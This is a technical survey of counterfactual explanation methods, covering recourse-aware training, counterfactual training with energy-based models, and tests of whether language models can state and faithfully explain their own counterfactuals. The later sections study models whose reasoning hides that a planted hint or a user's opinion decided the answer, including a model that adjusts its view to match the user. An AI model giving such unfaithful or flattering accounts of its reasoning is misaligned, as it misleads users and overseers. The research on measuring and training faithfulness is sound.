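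If C is a neural network, its slope varies, so there is no single weight for each outcome. Lin and colleagues average the slope along the straight line between the two lists of predictions, a method called integrated gradients. For example, if C squares a single prediction that rises from 1 to 3, the slope rises from 2 to 6 and averages 4. Multiplying this average by the prediction's change of 2 gives 8, which is exactly the change in C's output, 9 − 1.

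A long list of contributions can be hard to read, so Lin and colleagues keep the fewest favourable outcomes that together outweigh all the unfavourable ones. In the lending example, the lower losses alone outweigh the unfavourable outcomes.

Training is circular, because the agent predicts the results of its own future behaviour, which depends on those predictions. Lin and colleagues handle this with separate updates, using the reward to train only C and the observed outcomes to train the predictions. The reward therefore can't make a prediction stop matching its name, which removes one of the main causes of leakage in jointly trained bottlenecks.

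The design did not reduce performance in its designers' tests. The agents did as well as ordinary ones on two standard control problems, landing a spacecraft and balancing a pole on a cart. An agent with 17 named outcomes won nearly every game in a strategy game built on StarCraft II. An ordinary agent with the same narrow layer but no training on the outcomes failed to learn.

The explanations also exposed mistakes. With the cart near the right end of its track, the agent correctly pushed left, and the explanation pointed to the cart's position. In the mirror image, it still pushed left, towards the nearby edge, but the explanation pointed to the pole's angle, which suggests that the agent had never learned how dangerous the left edge was. In the strategy game, an agent lost a base because it was saving money for an attack elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found that it had probably never lost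 to that kind of attack in training.

Soundness covers only how the agent used its predictions, so a sound explanation can rest on a bad forecast. Someone also has to choose in advance which outcomes the agent predicts. Lin and colleagues left user tests for later work, and a related study gives some reason for caution. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared full descriptions of an agent's behaviour with descriptions of how it differed from a known agent. The full descriptions generally worked better when they were no longer than the contrastive ones, and no worse when they were longer. The study covered overall behaviour, not single choices, so it does not show that contrasts between two actions are unhelpful.

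## Training a model so that a search finds good counterfactuals

CF-CBM's training changed which concepts the model relied on, largely as a by-product of learning to generate counterfactuals. Other methods are designed only to change the predictor. They add no generator and still use an ordinary search to find the counterfactual for each input. Training moves the decision boundary so that this search returns more useful counterfactuals.

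### Training for an affordable route to approval

Suppose the applicant with income 4 and debt 2 can't earn more this year and can reduce the debt by at most 0.4, to 1.6. The applicant would then score −0.2, so the bank would still refuse the loan. A better search won't help, because no counterfactual is within the applicant's reach. The 2018 paper *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* defines recourse as a person's ability to get the outcome they want from a fixed model. It provides tools for checking whether a linear model offers recourse to everyone, but it doesn't change how the model is trained.

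Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse*, put recourse into the training objective. The developer first defines a set Δ of changes that a person could reasonably make, such as "income fixed, debt down by at most 0.4". Training then minimises the average of

ℓ(g(x), y) + λ · min over δ in Δ of ℓ(g(x + δ), 1)

where g(x) is the predicted probability of approval, y is the true label and ℓ is an ordinary classification loss. The first term is normal training. The second finds the allowed change that helps the applicant most and penalises the model if even that change is not enough.

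The idea comes from adversarial training, which finds the small change to an input that most damages a prediction and trains the model to resist it. Ross and colleagues instead train the model to let such changes alter its prediction, but only when the changes are allowed and move the prediction towards approval.

A model can satisfy the second term in two ways. One is to give more weight to debt, which the applicant can change. If the bank's rule became income − 2.5 × debt ≥ 0, the applicant would still score −1, but a debt of 1.6 would score exactly 0. The other is to lower the threshold for approval. The rule income − 2 × debt − 0.8 ≥ 0 would also make a debt of 1.6 sufficient, but it would approve some other people who had not changed anything. Either solution satisfies the objective, because making no change counts as an allowed change.

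Finding the best δ exactly would require a separate search for each training case at every step. Ross and colleagues approximate the loss near x with a straight line, which turns the problem into a linear program that is quick to solve. If each feature has its own limit, the solution moves every changeable feature to its limit in the helpful direction.

Training makes recourse more common but doesn't guarantee it. To get a guarantee, Ross and colleagues apply the best allowed change to each applicant in a held-out set, then set the approval threshold low enough that nearly all of them pass, with a margin in case the sample is unrepresentative. In their experiments, the procedure has at least a 95% chance of producing a model that gives at least 95% of people either approval or an allowed route to it. The guarantee assumes that future applicants come from the same population.

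### What the recourse objective achieved

Ross and colleagues tested the method on Adult, on two datasets about reoffending (Compas and Bail) and on German credit records. They allowed changes of up to 0.75 standard deviations in one or two features. The table shows the results before they applied the guarantee. They used the search of Wachter and colleagues to find the counterfactuals.

| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary training | Accuracy: recourse training | Refused people with recourse: ordinary training | Refused people with recourse: recourse training |
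|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 83.0% | 78.7% | 21.0% | 49.6% |
| Compas | 66.7% | 56.5% | 57.9% | 100% |
| Bail | 64.3% | 62.9% | 31.7% | 100% |
| German credit | 60.0% | 52.7% | 80.4% | 86.4% |

Ross and colleagues conclude that recourse improves without a noticeable loss of accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the ten-point drop in accuracy on Compas. Judging by their precision and recall figures, the share of defendants with a favourable prediction rose from about 72% to 98%. Giving everyone a favourable prediction would have been right about 55% of the time, and the trained model was barely more accurate. The perfect recourse rate on Compas is also based on only about ten refused people in a test set of 500, while the one on Bail is based on about 40.

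The Adult dataset gives better evidence. The share of people approved outright stayed at about a third, while recourse among the rest more than doubled. Adding the guarantee lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.64 to 0.53. For an ordinary model, the same guarantee lowered it from 0.70 to 0.40, so the training reduced the drop in F1 caused by the guarantee.

The objective does not require the changes to make sense. On Compas, the only changeable feature was the number of prior crimes, and one counterfactual lowered it from 2 to 0.667. Ross and colleagues argue that such features can count as changeable if the person can wait and apply again, but waiting does not normally reduce a count of past crimes. They also tried the method on film reviews, where the allowed change was to replace one noun or adjective with its antonym. The share of negative reviews that the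 model would reclassify as positive after one swap rose from 24% to 95%. In this case, training for recourse had mostly made the model easier to fool. For example, one swap produced "There's no unexcited pulse to Solaris", which does not praise the film.

On the tabular data, Ross and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the counterfactuals from real cases, and the classifiers did little better than guessing. This is only mild evidence that the counterfactuals are plausible, because a modest change to one or two features would be hard to detect anyway.

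### Reading a classifier as a model of its data

Altmeyer and colleagues' counterfactual training is also meant to make the counterfactuals plausible. Its main tool comes from joint energy-based models, which Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*.

A neural classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so ordinary training doesn't determine the overall level. Grathwohl and colleagues use this level to represent how common an input is. They define the energy of input x with class y as

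E(x, y) = −f(x)[y]

where f(x)[y] is the logit for class y, and they set the joint probability to p(x, y) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Z, where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Low energy means that the model treats the combination as common. Suppose one applicant has logits of 1 for refusal and 2 for approval, and another has 3 and 4. Both have a 73% probability of approval, but the model treats the second applicant as e² ≈ 7.4 times as common.

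To train the model on both tasks, Grathwohl and colleagues split the log-probability into log p(y | x) + log p(x). The first term is the ordinary classification objective. For the second, they generate samples by starting from noise and repeatedly moving towards lower energy, with some randomness at each step. Training lowers the energy of real data and raises the energy of the generated samples. As the samples come to resemble the data, these two effects cancel out.

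The resulting model classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard network. Most of the gap came from leaving out batch normalisation, a common training aid. The standard network's accuracy fell to 93.6% without it. When the researchers altered noise until each classifier was confident that it showed a car, the result still looked like unstructured noise for the standard network but had visible car features for the energy-based model. However, training was unstable, and runs regularly diverged and had to be restarted.

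### Counterfactual training step by step

Altmeyer and colleagues replace the samples generated from noise with counterfactuals. Each round of training works as follows:

1. Draw some training cases. For each one, choose a random target class y⁺ that differs from the current prediction, and a real case x⁺ from that class.
2. Run a gradient search from each training case towards its target class, for at most 30 steps by default.
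3. If the probability of the target class reaches a set threshold, keep the result as a "mature" counterfactual x′.
4. From the same search, keep the last point where no feature had changed by more than a small limit ε. This unfinished counterfactual serves as an adversarial example, xₐ.
5. Update the model's weights on ordinary batches of training data, with these points distributed among them.

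The full objective is to minimise

ℓ(M(x), y) + λ_div [E(x⁺, y⁺) − E(x′, y⁺)] + λ_adv ℓ(M(xₐ), yₐ) + λ_reg [E(x⁺, y⁺)² + E(x′, y⁺)²]

where M is the model and yₐ is the label of the case from which the search started. The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second lowers the energy of real target-class cases and raises the energy of counterfactuals. In a flexible network, this makes regions that attract searches but contain no real cases less attractive, so later searches tend to end closer to the data. The last term keeps the energies from growing without limit.

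In the loan example, suppose the bank's score is the logit for approval. The search has returned a counterfactual with income 4.2 and debt 1.6, which scores 0. The real borrower has income 6 and debt 1, scores 3, and repaid the loan. The gradient of the energy term for each coefficient is the counterfactual's value minus the real borrower's, which is −1.8 for income and 0.6 for debt. With a step size of 0.1, this term alone moves the coefficients from (1, −2) to (1.18, −2.06), which widens the gap between the real borrower's score and the counterfactual's.

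The adversarial term applies to the early part of the search, before any feature has changed by more than ε. If ε is 0.1, the search might pass through (4.05, 1.9) during this part. Training requires the model to keep refusing the applicant at that point, so a tiny change should not flip the decision. Ross and colleagues encourage the opposite. The two aims could be compatible if the changes allowed for recourse were much larger than ε, but neither paper tests the combination.

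### Protecting features that people cannot change

If income is fixed, the search can leave it unchanged. But comparing a counterfactual whose income is fixed at 4 with a real borrower whose income is 6 would penalise the model for a difference the applicant can't remove. Altmeyer and colleagues therefore copy the counterfactual's value for the fixed feature into the real case before comparing them. They do the same when a feature can move in only one direction and the real case lies in the other, such as when the real borrower is younger than the applicant.

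With income fixed, the counterfactual is (4, 1.5), and for the comparison, the real borrower's values change from (6, 1) to (4, 1). The income difference is then zero, so the energy term does not change the income coefficient. The debt difference is 0.5, so a step of 0.1 moves the debt coefficient from −2 to −2.05, which makes debt matter slightly more relative to income.

Altmeyer and colleagues prove that this masking reduces a classifier's sensitivity to the protected feature relative to the other features, under these assumptions:

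- The classifier is linear, with a softmax to convert logits into probabilities.
- Each class has a Gaussian distribution, and all classes share the same diagonal covariance matrix.
- At least one other feature is changeable and helps to distinguish the classes.

Under these assumptions, the difference between two classes' coefficients for a feature is proportional to the difference between their means. The energy term therefore tends to strengthen coefficients in the direction they already point, but it doesn't do this for a masked feature. The diagonal covariance means that features vary independently within each class, which is unlikely for income and debt. When features are dependent, one can also act as a proxy for another. A bank could protect age, for example, while the model infers much of it from the length of someone's credit history. Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that proxies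 can undermine the protection.

The result also doesn't guarantee that a smaller change will be enough for approval. After the update above, the applicant scores 4 − 4.1 − 1 = −1.1 and has to cut debt by 0.54 instead of 0.5, unless the rest of the rule changes too.

### Results on nine datasets

Altmeyer and colleagues compared counterfactual training with ordinary training of the same small network. They used four artificial datasets with two features each, the MNIST digits, and four tabular datasets, including California Housing (house prices) and Cred and GMSC (both credit risk). They protected the first feature in the artificial data, the top and bottom five rows of pixels in MNIST, and age in the tabular data.

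They measured implausibility in two ways. The first is the average distance from a counterfactual to real cases of the target class. The second, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the distribution of counterfactuals with that of real cases and is zero only if they match. Cost is the distance from the original input to a counterfactual that only just changes the decision. Sensitivity is the protected features' share of integrated gradients, the attribution method that Lin and colleagues used for their agents. In the table, negative percentages are improvements, and brackets mark differences that were not statistically significant.

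| Dataset | Implausibility: distance | Implausibility: distribution | Cost with protected features | Sensitivity: ordinary training | Sensitivity: counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters | −26% | −51% | −16% | 30.69 | 0.21 |
| Circles | −59% | −94% | −43% | 19.20 | 6.96 |
| Moons | −20% | (−8%) | −5% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Overlapping clusters | (+2%) | (+28%) | −41% | 24.55 | 0.59 |
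| Adult | (−0%) | −34% | (−4%) | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| California Housing | −11% | −63% | −44% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Cred | −10% | −50% | +18% | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| GMSC | −11% | −25% | −66% | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| MNIST | −6% | (+70%) | +35% | 0.35 | 0.17 |

On average, implausibility fell by 15.6% on the first measure and 25.3% on the second, and cost with protected features fell by 18.5%. Most of the gain on the first measure came from the artificial datasets, and the average reduction for the four tabular datasets was only about 8%. On the second measure, the average reduction is 37% without MNIST, whose figure has a standard error of 218 percentage points.

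The method needs plenty of mature counterfactuals. On the overlapping clusters, hardly any searches reached a high threshold, so the model had little to learn from. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest a similar problem on Adult, where many features are categorical.

The distance to counterfactuals and the model's sensitivity to protected features moved in opposite directions on three datasets. On Cred, the model stopped using age, yet counterfactuals with age fixed were 18% further from the original input. On MNIST, sensitivity to the protected pixels halved while distance rose by 35%. Altmeyer and colleagues attribute both increases to plausibility, since a more realistic counterfactual is often further away, and the ordinary MNIST network had adversarial counterfactuals close to the original input. On GMSC, distance fell by 66% even though sensitivity to age more than quadrupled. They offer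 three possible reasons for the higher sensitivity: the data violated the assumptions, other parts of the objective outweighed the protection, or integrated gradients used an unsuitable reference point. A bank can't infer from closer counterfactuals that its model relies less on age, so it has to measure both distance and sensitivity.

When no features were protected, cost rose by 1.7% on average, with changes ranging from a 40% fall on Circles to a 41% rise on MNIST.

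Validity often fell as well. Within 50 search steps, it dropped from 99% to 68% on Adult and from 100% to 72% on Cred, although it rose from 51% to 100% on Circles. Altmeyer and colleagues say a longer search would find more valid counterfactuals. But their plausibility and cost figures cover only the valid ones, so the results for Adult and Cred may leave out the hardest cases. The error estimates also come from resampling test cases, so they do not measure how much the results would vary across training runs.

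### Robustness and the parts of the objective

Counterfactual training made the models much harder to attack. When adversarial attacks changed each feature by up to 0.1, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to zero on some datasets, while the accuracy of the counterfactually trained models held up well. On unaltered data, accuracy was about the same except on GMSC, where counterfactual training lowered it substantially. Altmeyer and colleagues suspect that meaningless associations had inflated the ordinary model's accuracy there. The attacks show that the ordinary model was fragile, but it still classified more unaltered test cases correctly, and a lender would count the drop in accuracy as a real loss.

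Altmeyer and colleagues also trained models without the energy term or without the adversarial term. Each term improved plausibility and robustness by itself. The energy term accounted for most of the gain in plausibility, possibly because it had twice the weight. Using both terms gave better plausibility than the energy term alone on Adult and MNIST, but had no advantage over using either term alone on GMSC and Cred. The full objective gave the best robustness throughout.

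The results also depend on the search method used in training. ECCCo, the method from *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, gave the best results. It adds a penalty for high energy to the usual search. REVISE, which searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder, generally did worst and sometimes led to lower plausibility than ordinary training. Its autoencoder already makes the counterfactuals look realistic, so they reveal less about what the classifier still has to learn.

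The most important setting was λ_reg. If it was too low, plausibility often fell and cost rose. More search steps and more counterfactuals per round generally helped. A probability threshold of 0.5 worked best on most datasets, since more searches reached it.

Training a small convolutional network on MNIST took about 15 minutes normally and 30 to 45 minutes with counterfactuals. On artificial data, using the method for only the second half of training also worked, so developers may be able to fine-tune an existing model with it.

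### The comparisons that are missing

Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary network is a weak baseline. Comparing against it shows that their full method has an effect, but other ways of making a network more robust or better at modelling its data might produce much of the same benefit. The partial versions of their method resemble adversarial training and a joint energy-based model, but they are not tuned implementations of either.

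A comparison with standard adversarial training would show whether the energy term makes up for a known drawback of robust models, which is that their counterfactuals require larger changes to the input. In *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023) trained models on three datasets to resist increasingly large perturbations, and the required changes grew with robustness. With a limited search, average validity fell to zero once the perturbation limit exceeded 0.2. A robust model has to keep its decision the same throughout a region around each input, which pushes the decision boundary further away. The trade-off may depend on the training method, since *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (2023) reports a better balance between robustness and the size of the required changes with a variant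 of the standard procedure.

A comparison with a joint energy-based model would show whether counterfactuals are better training material than samples generated from noise. Earlier results suggest that the joint energy-based model would be hard to beat. On California Housing, *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* reports an average implausibility of 1.94 for an ensemble of ordinary networks and 0.69 for an ensemble of joint energy-based models, both with the ECCCo search. That is a 64% reduction, compared with 11% for counterfactual training on the same dataset. The percentages do not rank the methods, because the distance measures and models differed, but they show that energy-based training can make counterfactuals much more plausible without training on them.

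In the same experiment, the figures for the search of Wachter and colleagues were 1.13 and 0.99, so this simpler search gained much less from the better model. It also found more plausible counterfactuals in the ordinary networks than ECCCo did, because ECCCo is designed to follow what the model has learned, even when that is unrealistic. Altmeyer and colleagues tested both of their models with ECCCo, so their results are better evidence of what the networks learned than of the improvement a bank would see with a basic search.

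*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) aims to balance the strengths of adversarial training and joint energy-based models, so it would make a stronger baseline than either alone. None of these alternatives is designed to protect features that people can't change, so the masking step is the most distinctive part of counterfactual training.

### When to choose this over a generator

Changing the predictor makes sense when the decision rule is the problem. If a bank's model relies heavily on age, counterfactual training can reduce that dependence, whereas CounterNet's training cannot. Counterfactual training works with any classifier that supports gradients, and the bank can later change its search method without replacing the model.

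A generator is the better choice when the bank wants to keep its current classifier or needs an answer within milliseconds. A bank that wants both benefits could apply counterfactual training and then train a generator for the resulting model, but it would have to check that the generator preserves the gain in plausibility.

The method of Ross and colleagues is for the narrower case where the bank must make sure that nearly everyone it refuses has some way to qualify. The bank should check how many people the new model approves outright and whether those who follow the advice go on to repay. For decision trees and forests, which lack the gradients that both methods need, *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) presents a training method with the same aim.

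All of these methods let the developer decide which changes count as reasonable, and that choice can be unfair. Altmeyer and colleagues give the example of education, which may be harder to change for people from disadvantaged groups. A model that gives education more weight because the developer considers it changeable could make approval harder for those people. Before using such a model, a bank should measure how difficult its counterfactuals are to achieve for each group, as well as on average.

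## Training language models to state their own counterfactuals

The designs so far produce counterfactuals with a purpose-built search, formula or generator. People can instead ask a large language model for one directly. Suppose the bank gives a language model a written application with an income of 40,000 and a debt of 20,000, and the model refuses the loan. A loan officer asks what change would have led to approval, and the model answers that a debt of 15,000 would have been enough.

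Although the same network made the decision and wrote the explanation, the explanation may have little to do with the computation behind the refusal. The model could be repeating what people usually write about debt and loans. To test the claim, the officer can resubmit the application with the lower debt, using a new conversation so that the earlier refusal can't influence the new decision.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, call these self-generated counterfactual explanations. They are appealing partly because nobody has to compute gradients or solve an optimisation problem. According to Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tests by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues and by others in the same period found that the counterfactuals usually change the model's decision. Those tests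 did not measure whether the counterfactuals changed the input more than necessary.

### Measuring the distance beyond the minimum

Ordinary text can be edited in unlimited ways, so nobody can be sure they have found the smallest edit that changes a model's decision. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by using small tables that contain every possible input. In their income task, 80 ages and 24 levels of education combine to give 1,920 people, and the model predicts whether each earns more than $50,000. The other two tasks, on house prices and heart disease, have 1,600 and 1,936 cases. They asked each model about every case, so they could look up its decision on any counterfactual and find the nearest case with the opposite decision.

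They measured distance by taking the change in each feature as a fraction of its range and averaging over the features. Excess distance is the distance to the model's counterfactual minus the distance to the nearest valid one. In the loan example, if income and debt each run from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1, cutting debt from 2 to 1.5 changes it by 5% of its range. Averaging that with the unchanged income gives 0.025, the distance to the nearest valid counterfactual. If the model proposes an income of 8 and no debt, the distance is (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3 and the excess distance is 0.275. This proposal is valid but reveals almost nothing about where the boundary is.

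Mayne and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. They first asked for a counterfactual without mentioning size, then separately asked for the smallest change that would work. The table shows averages over the seven models, with excess distance calculated only for valid counterfactuals.

| Dataset | Validity: any change | Validity: smallest change | Excess distance: any change | Excess distance: smallest change |
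|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 36% | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 20% | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 27% | 0.36 | 0.02 |

The models went far past the boundary when they were not asked for small changes. When o3 had to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, 46% of its answers were the largest house in the table, with the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, most answers stopped short of the boundary. The models found an exact minimum 14.9% of the time with this request and 2.9% of the time without it.

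The low excess distances in the last column make the results look better than they are, because a tiny change usually works only for a case that was already close to the boundary. For an applicant, a suggested change that is too small is also worse than one that is larger than necessary. Someone who cuts their debt to 18,000 on the model's advice would be refused again, while someone who clears it would at least get the loan.

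### Why the models miss their own boundary

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's counterfactuals fail because its decision boundary moves when the wording changes. They reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B. Its decisions were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of its failed counterfactuals failed under all 50 wordings.

Another possible cause is that the models can't calculate the distance. Given one house and four alternatives, the three reasoning models picked the closest alternative at least 98% of the time. The other four did so only 58% to 72% of the time, so poor arithmetic may have contributed to their failures. But it can't explain the failures of o3, which answered all of these questions correctly.

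The most likely remaining cause is that the models don't predict their own decisions. Mayne and colleagues read 30 reasoning traces from a DeepSeek-R1 model. The model compared distances correctly but treated the boundary as belonging to some other model that it couldn't inspect. Instructions to imagine its own response to each candidate made little difference, raising validity on house prices from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would answer in a separate conversation. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of what a model computes, so the traces are weaker evidence than the other two tests, but the explanation suggests training models to predict their own decisions.

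### Newer tests and larger models

Larger models produce valid counterfactuals more often. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten models classify texts and then edit them to change their own classification. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded 4% of the time and the largest 89%. Across both tasks in the study, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

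The model was also asked to list the decisive words first and then change only those. In most comparisons, this produced the smallest edits and the best match with the words human annotators had marked as important. It did not reliably produce more edits that changed the model's decision, so a prompt can make a counterfactual look better to a reader without making it more accurate.

Kalyvas and colleagues published in September 2026 but used models from 2024 and did not measure excess distance, so their results can't show whether the strongest current models still go too far or stop short. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked the much newer Qwen3.5-397B a simpler question, whether its answer would change if someone removed a hint from the prompt. When the hint had decided the answer, the model recognised this only 19% of the time on exam questions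 and never on moral questions.

### Explanations that let an observer predict the model

A single counterfactual describes the model's behaviour on one altered input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposed a broader standard, counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets an observer predict the model's behaviour on altered inputs. The observer reads the input, output and explanation, then predicts the output for other inputs, or declines if the explanation gives no basis for a prediction. The paper scores explanations on generality (how well they extend to other inputs) and precision (whether the predictions match what the model does).

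If a bank tells a rejected applicant that a debt of 15,000 would have been low enough for approval, an observer can predict that the bank would also have approved the same applicant with a debt of 14,000, but not what it would decide for someone with a lower income. Stating the bank's whole rule would let the observer predict every decision correctly.

The observer can be a person or a language model, and Hong and Roth (2026) used both in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Training requires thousands of predictions, so the observer is usually a second language model, called the simulator.

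Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use a simulator to train the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Their main version works as follows:

1. Add a cue to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". The question without the cue is the counterfactual input.
2. Have the model answer both versions and write out its reasoning.
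3. Show the simulator the question with the cue, the reasoning and the answer, and have it predict the model's answer without the cue.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the model rewrite its reasoning until the simulator predicts correctly, with at most ten attempts.
5. Train the model towards reasoning that led to correct predictions and away from reasoning that did not, then repeat the process.

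The model may follow the cue, as long as its reasoning shows whether the cue made a difference. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model's reasoning mentioned her opinion and reached the same conclusion, but did not show that her opinion had affected the answer. After training, the model wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the same answer as before. A reader can now tell that the model would have answered differently without her opinion.

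### The gap between planted cues and ordinary questions

Hase and Potts report a 35-point improvement with planted cues. They also tested ordinary changes to benchmark questions, such as asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals or replacing "most" with "least". The improvement on these was only 2 points.

The two figures use different measures. The figure for ordinary changes is the simulator's plain accuracy, while the figure for planted cues is mostly the geometric mean of two rates: how often the simulator detects a cue that mattered, and how often it correctly dismisses one that did not. The geometric mean rises steeply when one of the rates starts near zero and improves. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, training raised the detection rate from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. If the cue decided a fifth of the answers, that rise would add only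 15 points to plain accuracy. This difference in measures therefore exaggerates the gap, but probably doesn't account for all of it.

Even the 2-point gain did not always come from better explanations. On two of the four datasets, a simulator that saw only the model's answers also improved, which means the answers had become easier to predict. On the other two, the benefit of reading the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0.

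The gains from training were also quite specific. Training on cues that favour an answer raised the geometric mean from 34% to 72% for that kind of cue. For cues against an answer, such as a fake comment marking it as incorrect, the mean rose only from 53% to 57%, even when the training included them. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between planted cues and ordinary changes. A developer who trains only on planted cues should therefore not expect the model to explain other decisions well.

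### Training a model to predict the effect of a cue

A developer can also train the model to answer the counterfactual question directly, without a simulator. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added hints such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and recorded the model's answers with and without them. They then trained a copy of the model to state whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. Qwen3-8B got both parts right 8.9% of the time before this training and 83.4% afterwards.

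The copy learns to explain the original model's decisions, but this training can also change the copy's own decisions. Suppose a loan application includes a broker's note saying that other lenders refused the applicant. The original model refuses the loan with the note and approves it without, so the correct explanation is that removing the note would change the decision. If training makes the copy approve the loan either way, that explanation is still true of the original model but false of the copy.

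Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied what a model does in this situation. They minimised

explanation loss + λ × KL(original model's answers ‖ trained model's answers)

The second term penalises changes in the model's ordinary answers, measured by KL divergence. The penalty reduced these changes but did not eliminate them. The explanations used in training all described the model's old behaviour. But where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints on exam questions, 82% for moral judgements that depended on how the prompt framed the story, and 63% for refusals that depended on the user's stated role.

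Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new. Guo, Ruis and colleagues suspected that the training explanations must stay roughly accurate as the model changes. To test this, they regenerated the explanations at every step and made a chosen share of them wrong. The effect appeared when at least 70% were correct and disappeared at 60%. The results of a test with different learning rates did not fit this account, so other conditions probably matter too.

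In practice, a developer may not have to collect new explanations every time the model changes. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on both answers to nonsense questions and explanations for real ones. The model then correctly explained how hints affected its answers to those nonsense questions 90.5% of the time, although its training included no explanations for them. However, each model handled only one kind of cue, so these results don't show that the skill extends to other causes.

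### Finding causes in real conversations

Planted cues are convenient because the researcher knows in advance what might have influenced the model. In ordinary use, the cause could be anything in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE, an automated procedure that finds odd behaviour in real conversations and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. For its evaluation data, it works as follows:

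1. Run the model 30 times on each prompt, mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots.
2. Have an investigator, usually the language model Claude Opus 4.6, look for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses. It writes a fixed yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour.
3. Have the investigator edit the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and collect 30 new responses each time. Another model applies the fixed question to every response.
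4. Have a judge score how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and discard weak investigations.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to max − 1 and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma claimed that the range was 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, it did so in 1 of 30. Other edits narrowed down the cause:

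| Version of the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| Original, with "max" and "min" | 87% |
| Both renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" renamed | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed | 7% |
| Renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |

Gemma evidently relied on names that suggest the limits of a range. The rest of the script had little influence, and even a comment with the correct explanation barely helped.

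A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so a counterfactual changes how often a behaviour occurs rather than a single decision. Karvonen and colleagues turn each experiment into a claim that a certain edit would change the rate by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out the rest. The wide gap is sensible because a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points with 30 responses. The training data use only 10 responses per prompt, which raises the standard error to about 16 points, so more of those labels will be wrong.

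### What models learned from these experiments

Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to answer "yes" or "no" to such claims about their own responses, using roughly 40,000 claims for each model. Claude Opus investigated Qwen3-8B, so Qwen3-8B might have benefited from the stronger model's knowledge. To rule this out for Qwen3.5-397B, the researchers had it investigate itself.

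Both models improved substantially on new investigations. The researchers compared them with Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without special training. They measured the probability that a model ranked a random true claim above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. Both trained models scored within 0.03 of Opus on every set, including conversations from an automated safety-testing tool that the training data did not cover.

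The researchers also tested the models on planted cues, which were not part of the training. The cue had determined the answer in half of the cases in each test, so a model that always gives the same reply scores 50%.

| Model | Task | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Moral judgements | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | Exam questions | 50% | 65% | 83% |
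| Qwen3.5-397B | Moral judgements | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Exam questions | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Accuracy rose in all four tests, a broader generalisation than Hase and Potts found, but the trained models made opposite mistakes. On exam questions, Qwen3-8B attributed its answer to the cue in 53% of the cases where the cue had made no difference. Qwen3.5-397B hardly ever made that mistake, but it identified only 11% of the cases where the user's opinion had decided its moral judgement. Its rankings of the cases were better than its yes-or-no answers, so a lower threshold for answering "yes" would help.

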